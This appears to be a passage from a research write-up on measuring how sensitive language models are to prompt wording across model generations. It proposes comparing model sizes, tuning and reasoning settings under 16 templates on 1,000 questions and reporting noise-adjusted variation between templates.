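The studies above use different models, templates, tasks and scoring rules, so comparing their spreads by year can't show a trend. To measure one, an evaluator would give the same templates and questions to successive generations of models and score the answers by the same rule. Open-weight families are the best place to start because their old versions remain available, whereas companies can withdraw old closed models.

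Evaluators can separate the possible causes of lower sensitivity by choosing which models to compare. Comparing two sizes from one generation tests the effect of size, and comparing a base model with its tuned version tests the effect of instruction tuning. Running the same model with and without reasoning tests the effect of reasoning. Comparing successive generations of about the same size shows whether newer training has helped in some other way.

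The evaluator could use the design proposed earlier for GPQA-Diamond, with 16 templates, two runs of each and a checked judge. A set of 1,000 questions of widely varying difficulty would keep every generation of models from scoring near 0% or 100%, and would require 32,000 answers per model. Under the same noise assumptions as before, randomness in decoding would give each template's average a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for a model near 50% accuracy. If the templates' true averages varied with a standard deviation of 1 point, the evaluator would detect that variation more than 80% of the time.

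For each model, the evaluator would subtract the noise and report how much the odds of a correct answer vary between templates, along with the PSS for individual questions. If both fall from one generation to the next at similar accuracy, models are becoming less sensitive to wording. Running a second set of long tasks with the same few scaffolds for every generation would show whether sensitivity to tools and context management is also falling.
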